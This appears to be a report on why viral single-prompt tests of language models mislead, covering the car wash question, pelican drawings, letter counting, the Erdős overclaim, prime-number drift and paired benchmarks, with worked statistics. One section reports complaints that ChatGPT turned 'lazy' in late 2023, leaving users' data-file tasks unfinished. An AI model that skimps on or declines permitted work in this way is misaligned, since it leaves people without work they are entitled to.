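The claim also became broader as it spread. Kevin had reported one answer from each of four services. Jo states in the abstract that every major model tested recommended walking, and names Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, but the experiment used only one version of Claude. IBM reports that sceptics on social media took the results as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all. The broader claims are understandable, since the later writers had seen many more failures than Kevin had. But someone who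 saw only the final claim would not know how many models or runs it was based on.

When strangers repeat a test and get the same wrong answer from the same services, the first person is unlikely to have faked the screenshot or hit a rare bad run. Repeating the test works best in the first days. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky warned that people who tried the question later would not get the same result, because the models had by then learned the answer from sites such as Reddit. A correct answer in March therefore didn't disprove Kevin's result from February.

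The model named in a screenshot may not be the one that wrote the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that diverted some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this affected independent benchmark results. On one test, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks overall, but only 17.6% of those on which the diversion happened. Someone who posts a poor answer from "Fable 5" may therefore be posting one from Opus 4.8. This may not matter to customers, who get the diverted answer either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do.

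### Which results people share

Most answers from language models are too ordinary to share, and the ones that spread tend to be surprising and easy to understand at a glance. A wrong answer to the car wash question needs no explanation, whereas an error in a tax calculation would take several paragraphs to describe, even though it may cost the user far more.

Humour helps informal tests spread. IBM describes another popular puzzle from Phil Nguyen, who posts comic videos of conversations with chatbots. Nguyen told several of them about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The cup was upside down, but the chatbots insisted it was unusable, and ChatGPT suggested it was a novelty gift. When Nguyen turned it the right way up on camera, ChatGPT said it must be a reversible cup. Its refusal to be corrected makes the video funnier than the first mistake alone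 would.

Danilevsky attributes the appeal of these puzzles largely to an engineer's habit of trying to break any new technology to see what happens. That explains why people look for failures, but at a launch many of them are looking for something impressive.

kuber.studio, a personal blog, describes how the same five demonstrations filled the writer's feed within an hour of Astra's release:

- a copy of the block-building game Minecraft, made from one prompt
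- a self-portrait of the model, painted in the program MS Paint
- the pelican on a bicycle
- a ball bouncing inside a rotating box
- a game controller drawn as an SVG

All five produce something visual, and viewers already know roughly how it should look. The blogger argues that this is why the pelican remains more popular than tests with secret questions, which are better designed. Anyone can see that the bicycle finally has pedals without reading a research paper. The blogger also complains that developers can prepare for a fixed set of demonstrations, but concedes that nothing can replace a good demo.

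What a viewer can check by eye is quite limited, though. Take the ball in the rotating box. When the ball hits a moving wall and bounces without losing energy, its new velocity should be

$$v' = v - 2\left[(v - w)\cdot n\right]n$$

where $v$ is the ball's velocity before the bounce, $w$ is the velocity of the wall at the point of contact, and $n$ is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the wall. A program that leaves out $w$ treats the wall as if it were standing still. If the box turns slowly, the result will still look fine to most people. They would notice at once if the ball fell through the wall, so the demonstration is good at exposing gross errors and bad at exposing subtle ones. Similarly, a short video of a Minecraft copy shows that the blocks appear, but it may not show whether the game still works after ten minutes.

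The choice of what to post can also badly distort how often something seems to happen. Let $f$ be the model's true failure rate on a question, $a$ the probability that someone who sees a failure posts it, and $b$ the probability that someone who sees a correct answer posts it. The share of posts that show a failure is then

$$\frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)b}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a model a question it gets wrong 5% of the time. Fifty of them see a failure, and 40% of those post it, which makes 20 posts. Of the 950 who see a correct answer, 2% post it, which makes 19. Someone reading these posts would conclude that the model fails about half the time, ten times the true rate, even though every post is genuine.

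The same arithmetic can make a model look better than it is. If 5% of attempts at a game produce something spectacular, and people are 20 times as likely to post those as the dull ones, about half of the posted games will be spectacular. Reading more posts doesn't correct the error, because people selected all of them in the same way. It would help to know how many people tried the prompt and posted nothing, but nobody records that.

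### Ten problems that someone had already solved

In October 2025, an informal report about something useful GPT-5 had done became inaccurate as people passed it on.

Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them famously hard, and marks some as open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, which had all been open for decades.

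Bloom replied that a problem counts as open on his site when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found such papers, so Sellke's wording about the list was accurate but Weil's was false. The phrase "found solutions" made the mistake easier because it can mean either locating existing solutions or working out new ones. The Decoder criticised another OpenAI researcher, Bubeck, for using that phrase while knowing what the model had contributed.

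Other OpenAI staff repeated Weil's claim, and criticism of it spread just as fast. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. Weil's post then disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

Some of the criticism then went too far. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references to other people's work, and it was Weil who had presented the results as new. Olson also treated the episode as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was unclear, but an executive's careless post is weak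 evidence about that.

Bloom thought the model's ability to search the literature was useful, and impressive enough without exaggeration. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao also thought AI's most immediate value in mathematics was to speed up work such as literature searches. Forgotten papers can be difficult to find when authors use different terms for the same idea. Models have since solved problems that really were open, but in October 2025 that would have been a far bigger achievement than what GPT-5 had done.

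The person who kept the list discredited this claim within days by explaining what "open" meant. Users who complained about Claude had to wait longer for an answer because the relevant records were on Anthropic's servers, and the first bug had been active for about a month before the company fixed it. Anyone could check the car wash failures by asking the question again, but no record could settle the argument about what those failures implied for the intelligence of language models.

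### From one answer to a verdict

Failing an easy task doesn't necessarily mean that a language model will fail at harder ones, because models acquire their abilities differently from people. But people who see a striking answer usually have to guess what else the model can do, and it is natural to imagine a person who gave the same answer. An adult who proposed walking to the car wash without the car would seem seriously confused, and we would hesitate to trust them with anything harder. This is reasonable with people, because almost everyone who can write software or pass a chemistry exam also knows that a car has to be at the car wash.

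The same habit can make a success look too impressive. A person who produced ten solutions to old Erdős problems would probably be a great mathematician, but a model that can search an enormous literature may produce them by finding the right papers. In both cases the audience sees the result and imagines the process a human would have needed. This interpretation is based on what people wrote about these episodes, so it can't show how common such reasoning is among people who read the posts without commenting.

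People also draw conclusions about different things from these cases. All four services Kevin tested gave the wrong answer, so his post gave no reason to prefer one over another, and the sceptics drew conclusions about AI as a whole. The Erdős episode mainly damaged OpenAI's credibility, even though the model had performed well. People compare different models' pelican drawings side by side, so the results can directly affect how they rank the models.

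It is harder to establish how far any of this changes what people use. Willison, in *Anthropic*, judged that the bugs had notably harmed the company's reputation for serving its models reliably. He follows the field closely and his opinion is informed, but he didn't measure the effect. The 1,499 points on Hacker News measure attention, and a reader can vote for a funny post without thinking less of ChatGPT.

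Isolating the effect of a viral result would require comparing how people used a model before and after they saw the result, while accounting for new models, price changes and anything else that could have moved customers at the same time. The Claude bugs would be an especially difficult case because some customers who left in September 2025 may have read the complaints, while others may have received the bad answers themselves.

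## What one run of one prompt can establish

Kevin's post about the car wash contained one answer from each of four services. This shows that each service failed once, but it is very weak evidence of how often they fail. In February 2026 Opper, a startup that sells access to many companies' models through one service, tried to measure how often 53 models fail.

Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* how Opper asked each model the 50-metre version of the question once, then ten more times. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Opper used each provider's default settings and published the data from all the runs. Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since the article promotes the company's tools for adding context to prompts as a remedy for unreliable models.

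On the single run, 11 models said "drive", but only five said it in all ten later runs. The table shows those 11 models and GLM-4.7, which failed the single run.

| Model | Single run | Ten more runs | True pass rates that fit the ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Pass | 10 | 69–100% |
| GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning | Pass | 8 | 44–97% |
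| GPT-5 | Pass | 7 | 35–93% |
| GLM-4.7 | Fail | 6 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Pass | 5 | 19–81% |
| Sonar Pro | Pass | 4 | 12–74% |
| Sonar | Pass | 0 | 0–31% |

The overall pass rate was nearly the same on the single run (11 out of 53, or 21%) and the ten-run test (106 out of 530, or 20%). Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" on the ten-run test, but passing ten times in a row is a harder standard than passing once.

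The single run was much worse at identifying which models were good. Someone relying on it would have picked Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, over GLM-4.7. Sonar supported its one correct answer with the odd argument that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the ten later runs it gave much the same argument but concluded "walk" each time.

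### How much ten runs can rule out

Opper reported only the counts, so I calculated the 95% confidence intervals in the last column of the table. I assumed that a model's chance of passing stays the same across runs and that one run doesn't affect the next.

A model that passes with probability $p$ then passes ten times in a row with probability $p^{10}$. The interval stops where a result at least this good would happen only 2.5% of the time:

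$$p^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

A model that fails three times in ten on average could, with some luck, pass all ten runs. A model that passes none of ten could have a true pass rate as high as 31%. One pass in one run rules out only true pass rates below 2.5%.

Demonstrating high reliability takes many runs. By this method, a tester needs 72 passes without a failure to show that a model passes at least 95% of the time, and 368 to show at least 99%.

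Ten runs are enough to distinguish a model that always passes from one that never does, but not to show that a model scoring 10/10 is better than one scoring 8/10. If two equally good models run ten times each and fail twice between them, both failures fall on the same model 47% of the time. Ten runs per model are therefore too few to support Opper's labels, "the only reliable AI models" for the five and "close" for the other two.

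Opper also had the data company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% said "drive". Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, with seven passes in ten runs, is about as reliable as the average human, and that people did better than 48 of the 53 models. The last figure should be 46, because seven models in Opper's table scored above 71.5%. Those seven may not all be better than people, because a model with a true pass rate of exactly 71.5% would pass eight or more times in 42% of ten-run tests.

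The human figure is the share of people who chose "drive", and most of them would quite possibly give the same answer every time. GPT-5 changed its answer from run to run, which is a different kind of unreliability even if the percentages match.

### Ranking two models on one run each

Suppose model A passes a task 80% of the time and model B passes it 60% of the time. If someone runs each of them once, there are three possible outcomes:

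- both pass or both fail, with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$
- only A passes, with probability $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$
- only B passes, with probability $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$

The test can't separate the models 56% of the time. When it does, it ranks the worse model first in $0.12/0.44$, or 27%, of cases. Even with this large a difference in ability, a side-by-side screenshot of one answer from each model would often mislead.

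More runs make the comparison more reliable, but slowly. With ten runs of each model, the worse one still comes out ahead about one time in ten. A standard significance test would need about 80 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In Opper's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed four times out of ten, and a separate entry called "Gemini 2.5 Pro EU" passed twice. The names suggest that these are the same model on different servers. If so, luck alone would often produce a gap this large, though a reader could easily attribute it to the European servers.

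### Posting the best attempt

The previous section looked at what happens when many people try a prompt and only some of them post. One person who keeps trying can cause a similar distortion. If a model builds a working game from one prompt only one time in five, the chance of at least one working game in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Someone can run a prompt many times and post only the best result. The prompt and the output are real and unedited, but viewers will assume that the model usually does this well, when it usually doesn't. Critics can do the same with the worst result. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

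Choosing the best of several drawings gives a model an advantage, even though drawings have no pass mark. If one of two equally good models makes five drawings and the other makes one, each of the six is equally likely to be the best. The model with five attempts therefore wins five times out of six, ignoring ties.

A report that shows one result should also say how many attempts there were and show the other results. Willison does this for Claude Fable 5.2 in *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*. He shows the drawing made at the second-highest reasoning level, calls it "the best result I got", and links to the drawings from the other levels. At the highest level, the model used up 128,000 tokens of thinking and never produced an image. Someone who had tried only that level could honestly have reported that Fable 5.2 can't draw a pelican.

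### The system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. People who use a finished product rarely see it, and it won't appear in their screenshots.

Jo's first experiment showed how much a system prompt can matter. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question wrong in all 20 runs. It got 17 out of 20 right with a ten-line prompt that told it to set out the situation, task, action and result but didn't mention cars.

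Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the 33 models that never passed in Opper's ten runs, which used default settings and no system prompt. A bit of general advice was enough to fix most of that failure. Wunderlich is therefore wrong, at least about Sonnet 4.5, to write of this group that "the correct answer isn't accessible to them."

The fix turned out to be fragile. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the same four-step instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only the text around them changed:

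| Text around the instructions | Passes |
|---|---|
| Short general-purpose prompt | 20/20 |
| InterviewMate's prompt of over 60 lines, with one job candidate's profile | 6/20 |
| The same long prompt, with another candidate's profile | 0/20 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The short prompt also passed 100 out of 100 runs in a repeat test, so its true pass rate under those conditions is above 96%. Sonnet 4.6's extended thinking was off throughout because setting the temperature disables it.

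Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for encouraging the model to answer before it has worked anything out. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, since early tokens influence later ones. But the long prompt also told the model to act as a candidate in a job interview and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. The experiment didn't test these instructions separately, so any of them could have contributed.

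Jo also reports that InterviewMate's original correct answer, which prompted the research, was not reproducible and probably had little to do with the reasoning instructions.

Jo also found a bug in InterviewMate's software. It treated "should i walk or drive" as almost identical to "tell me about yourself" because both have 22 characters, so it could return a stored interview answer without calling the model. A user who posted that answer would have wrongly blamed the model for it.

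### The reasoning level and the model version

In Opper's test, the reasoning version of xAI's Grok-4-1 passed eight times out of ten and the non-reasoning version never passed. But reasoning doesn't guarantee success, since Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro also scored zero.

GPT-5.2 also scored zero, but Opper tested it only at its default reasoning level. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article on the model's release, says users can choose among five levels, from "none" to "x-high". Opper's result is useful to developers who keep the default, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 does at the other levels.

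In the pelican test, the reasoning level can change a model's apparent rank. When Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026, Willison compared its drawings with those of Google's larger models and called the difference in quality "quite stark". He had run Hydrogen at the "high" reasoning level and missed a higher one, "xhigh".

At the "high" setting, Hydrogen drew a plain pelican on a basic red bicycle over flat green ground. The drawing used 5,311 output tokens, cost 4 cents and took 19 seconds. At "xhigh", it drew a detailed pelican riding along a beach with a fish in its basket. That drawing used 31,477 tokens, cost 24 cents and took more than two and a half minutes. Willison judged the second drawing competitive with those from Gemini 4 Neon, a more expensive model.

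Each level has only one drawing, so some of the improvement may be luck. The extra work also removed the reason to choose the cheaper model. Gemini 4 Carbon, which sits above Neon in Google's range, made a richly detailed pelican at its lowest level for 9 cents. It would cost 18 cents at the full price Google charges from December, still less than Hydrogen's best drawing.

The name on a screenshot can also cover several different models. In Opper's test, Claude Opus 4.6 passed every time and Opus 4.5 never did, so "Claude failed the car wash test" and "Claude passed it" were both true that month. GPT-5 passed seven times, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never passed. The newer models may have been worse at the question, or a lower default reasoning level may have caused the drop.

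The time of a test may also affect its result. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports daily and weekly cycles in GPT-4o's performance on one physics problem. The researchers kept the prompt, temperature and model version fixed and asked the question ten times every three hours for almost three months. If such cycles are common, ten runs in one afternoon sample only that afternoon's performance, and the intervals in the table above are too narrow.

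### Did GPT-4 take a winter break?

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. In *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, Jeffrey describes a user who asked it to fill in a data file. ChatGPT completed one entry as a template and left the rest to the user. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. Some people suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that humans slow down in December.

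The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 954 times (quoted in Willison, 2023). The system prompt gave the month as May in half of the runs and as December in the other half. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 4.9%. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave $p < 2.28 \times 10^{-7}$.

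This was much better evidence than a screenshot, but others couldn't reproduce the result. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, wrote in a post embedded by Science Times (2023) that he still found no effect "at N=240". He also argued that Lynch's t-test was invalid because answer lengths aren't normally distributed. Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no difference. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a smaller attempt, with 80 answers per month, which gave $p \approx 0.089$, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

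Arawjo's objection to the t-test is weak. The test requires the averages to be roughly normally distributed, and with 477 answers in each group they will be, unless a few answers are extraordinarily long. The failed replications are a bigger problem for Lynch, but how big depends on how large they were.

Lynch's numbers are enough for a rough calculation. His $p$-value corresponds to a gap of about 5.2 standard errors, which gives the standard error of the gap and then the typical spread of individual answers, $\sigma$:

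$$SE \approx \frac{212}{5.2} \approx 41, \qquad \sigma \approx \frac{41}{\sqrt{2/477}} \approx 630 \text{ characters}$$

With 80 answers per month, the standard error rises to about 100 characters. If the true difference were what Lynch found, a study of that size would detect it only 56% of the time, so its failure to do so is hardly evidence against his finding.

With 240 answers per month, the chance of detecting an effect as large as Lynch's rises to 96%. It is unclear from Arawjo's post whether he collected 240 answers per month or 240 in total, in which case the chance is about 74%. Assuming his task was comparable, his result is decent evidence against an effect that large, but he could easily have missed a smaller one.

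Press coverage didn't settle the matter. Jeffrey wrote that others had independently reproduced Lynch's result but didn't name them. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* repeated the 5% figure but called the winter hypothesis unproven. In February, Fortune (2024) still mentioned the hypothesis as one possible explanation.

Even if Lynch's difference was real, it didn't explain the complaints very well. Users complained that ChatGPT refused to finish their work, and a program that is 5% shorter may be just as complete. Lynch also used only one task, and repeating it 954 times couldn't show how the model behaves on other tasks.

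His choice of two months is also a problem, because changing the date can alter a model's answers for reasons unrelated to holidays. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested this on six open models. Many such models receive the current date automatically in their system prompt, so the same question sent on two different days becomes two different prompts. The researchers always took the top-scoring token and kept everything else fixed, so only the date could change the answers.

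Changing the date within the range 2024 to 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of benchmark answers between right and wrong. Moving it by one day switched 4.3%. Overall scores moved by only about two percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. A typical answer's length changed by 5% to 27%, depending on the model, though such changes can also cancel out in an average.

The models didn't share a seasonal pattern. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates had an unusually large effect on one small Llama model, while for two other models the year mattered more than the month. None of the six models was GPT-4 Turbo, so these results can't show what happened in Lynch's test. But they make a real difference between "May" and "December" believable without any theory about winter. To test that theory, Lynch would have needed to try all twelve months on several tasks. The results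 would have supported it only if the short answers clustered around the holidays.

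## What a single puzzle measures

A model that solves a puzzle every time may still do badly on similar ones. One of the best-known puzzles is to count the r's in "strawberry". For a long time, even the largest models answered that there were two.

### Counting letters through tokens

The usual explanation is that models read tokens. A model receives "strawberry" as a number for each token, never as a sequence of letters (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that GPT-4 splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn this from its training data. It also has to learn the spelling many times over, because a capital letter, a space or a bracket can change the split. The variants of "strawberry" that Rabe and colleagues list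 use 22 different tokens.

Tokens make counting harder, but they don't make it impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens:

$$\#_r(\text{strawberry}) = \#_r(\text{str}) + \#_r(\text{aw}) + \#_r(\text{berry}) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3$$

A model's vocabulary is finite, so it could in principle learn the number of r's in every token and add them up.

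Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested how much splitting words into tokens matters by giving seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 89% of the time. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.05 on average). The length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) correlated more strongly. "Strawberry" has ten letters and three r's, so it is hard in both respects. Tokens had a clearer effect when models had to locate the first appearance of a letter in a word. Accuracy on that task fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

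Two studies of small open models suggest that a model that gives the wrong count often has the correct one in its internal state. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained simple classifiers to read the letter count from a model's internal state at the end of the word. At most layers, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. The models' own answers were close to the 33% accuracy expected from random guessing, and the final layers tended to shift probability away from the correct count. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found a similar pattern when models counted repeated words. A component near the end of the network replaced the correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

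A classifier's success shows that researchers can extract the count, but not that the model could use it. Datta and colleagues also required an immediate answer, with no working. They found that the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", whatever the word. Someone who asked such a model how many r's are in "car" would get the right answer nearly every time and might conclude from that one puzzle that the model could count.

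### Strawberry, cranberry and strawberrry

A model can also pass the strawberry question and still be bad at counting letters. Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same data and built information about spelling into one of them. The ordinary model said that "strawberry" had two r's, and the modified one said three. On a benchmark that included 2,450 letter-counting questions, the modified model was right only 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary model.

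Larger models now usually pass. Opper AI's *How many r's in Strawberry?* polled 11 models, and eight correctly answered "three". Llama 4 Scout spelled the word correctly letter by letter but then counted two r's. When Opper AI asked four newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, all four answered correctly, and Fable 5's answer included a remark that the question was famous. Models that reason at length before answering do better on tasks like this, although *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that reasoning only partly solves the problem and uses a very large number of tokens.

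Slightly changed versions of a puzzle are more informative than the original. On 28 April 2026, the official ChatGPT account announced that the app could count the r's in "strawberry" "at long last". TechRadar (2026) reported that users could still make it fail by asking about "cranberry". That word also has three r's, so a model that answered "three" to every such question would have passed. The failure suggests the improvement on "strawberry" didn't carry over to a very similar word.

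Adding an extra r to "strawberry" catches a model that is repeating the well-known answer, because the correct count changes from three to four. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *How many rs in strawberrry*, a user reported that several Gemini 2.0 models all got the misspelt word wrong. The test isn't perfect, since Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote "strawberry" in its reply and may have taken the extra letter for a typing error.

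### Did GPT-4 forget how to spot primes?

In July 2023, GPT-4 appeared to have lost an ability because it gave a fixed answer to questions about prime numbers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions. One test told the model to think step by step about whether numbers such as 17077 were prime. Accuracy on prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told the magazine that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

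Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite" (not prime). They tried 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could test for primes, and OpenAI's later training had only changed which answer the model usually gave.

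Chen and colleagues then added 500 randomly chosen composite numbers to their own test. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This seems to support the original claim, because the March version recognised about 70% of the composites, which it could not have done by always answering "prime".

But random composites are often easy. In the range they used, from 1,000 to 20,000, about 67% of composite numbers end in 5 or an even digit. A model that checked only the last digit, and otherwise said "prime", would get every prime right and 67% of the composites, for a total of

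$$\frac{100\% + 67\%}{2} \approx 84\%$$

This is almost exactly the March version's score. A model with very limited ability could therefore score 84%, though the match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this rule. In the examples Chen and colleagues print, the model correctly rejects an even number and a multiple of 5, but miscalculates when it divides 4323 by 3.

Still, the June version no longer wrote out its steps when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the researchers didn't ask for steps, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, so most of the gap came from the written steps. Users who relied on those steps were worse off, whether or not the model's underlying ability was intact.

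The same study's coding test shows that a score can fall while the model improves. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered dropped from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version.

### Changing one fact

The right answer to the viral car wash question is always "drive", so the question has the same weakness as a primality test containing only primes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that a correct answer is therefore ambiguous. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving.

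A second question can distinguish between these. Suppose the user wants to go to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The user no longer needs to bring the car, so walking is the better answer. This is a paired test, in which two versions of a question differ in one fact that changes the right answer.

Li and colleagues call the version with the hidden requirement "Active" and the version without it "Removed". Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model says "drive" in the Active version, and $p_R$ the probability that it says "drive" in the Removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

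$$S = p_A - p_R$$

They also convert it into an accuracy score, selective balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

$$SBA = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

The table shows what four simple kinds of model would score.

| Behaviour | Score on the viral question ($p_A$) | $p_R$ | $S$ | $SBA$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives only when the car is needed | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
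| Always says "drive" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always says "walk" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

A model that always answers "drive" gets full marks on the viral question, even though its answer does not depend on the car.

The formulas also show when ordinary accuracy is misleading:

$$p_A - SBA = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}$$

Here $p_R$ is how often the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and $1 - p_A$ is how often it misses a requirement that applies. If the first error is more common, accuracy on the Active questions alone makes the model look better than it is.

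### Seven models, fourteen distances

Li and colleagues first examined the car wash question in seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect. They compared the probabilities of the words "walk" and "drive" at the point where the model would answer:

$$s = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

A positive $s$ favours walking. For example, $s = 0.9$ means that "walk" is about 2.5 times as probable as "drive".

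They measured $s$ at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The decision to drive should depend on distance for the coffee shop but not for the car wash, because the car has to be there. A model that fully accounted for this requirement would therefore favour driving to the car wash about equally strongly at every distance.

None of the seven models behaved like that. Each model's preference for walking to the car wash weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for coffee. Needing the car shifted the score towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but in six of the models this wasn't enough to overcome the preference for walking short distances. At 100 metres, those models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question.

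GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open models in the study, favoured driving in all six. The table compares it with three of the models that failed.

| Model | $s$ for coffee, 10 m | $s$ for car wash, 10 m | Average shift from needing the car | First tested distance that favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
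| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B passed even though needing the car moved its score less than it moved Qwen3-32B's. The main difference is that GPT-OSS-120B had little preference for walking to begin with, and by 500 metres it favoured driving even to get coffee. Scores aren't strictly comparable between models, because some give more extreme probabilities on everything, but the comparison makes it hard to credit GPT-OSS-120B's success to a better grasp of what a car wash requires.

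Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a broader set of 500 prompts they wrote. Some of its questions involve "presence constraints", where an object has to be at the destination, as a car has to be at a car wash. GPT-OSS-120B answered only 31.7% of those correctly, the second-lowest score. Someone who had seen only its six correct preferences on the car wash question would have expected it to be among the best.

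Li and colleagues emphasise that the car wash and coffee curves have similar shapes, with correlations of at least 0.80. This similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. The better evidence is that the car wash curves fall at all. The method also records a model's preference before it writes anything, so the same model might choose differently if it could reason first.

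### One hundred pairs

HOB wasn't a good paired test, because many of its rewritten questions changed more than the hidden requirement. Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs and found that only four met their standard for a minimal change. They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios, each with two versions that differ as little as possible. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry.

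Five people judged each version of each scenario. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action and the edit reversed it. They finalized the scenarios before running any model on them, then had ten models choose between two options seven times per version. In the table, $p_A$ and $p_R$ refer to the option that the hidden requirement calls for, which is "drive" in the car wash example.

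| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ | $SBA$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
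| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

All ten models applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well each of them did. Counting the Removed questions as well as the Active ones also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, which would put it first on the Active questions alone, but it fell to fourth. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the first five models overlap.

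The human raters had a selectivity of 0.867, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded it. The difference is far too small to show that the model is better than people. The human figure is also biased upward, because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to select the scenarios.

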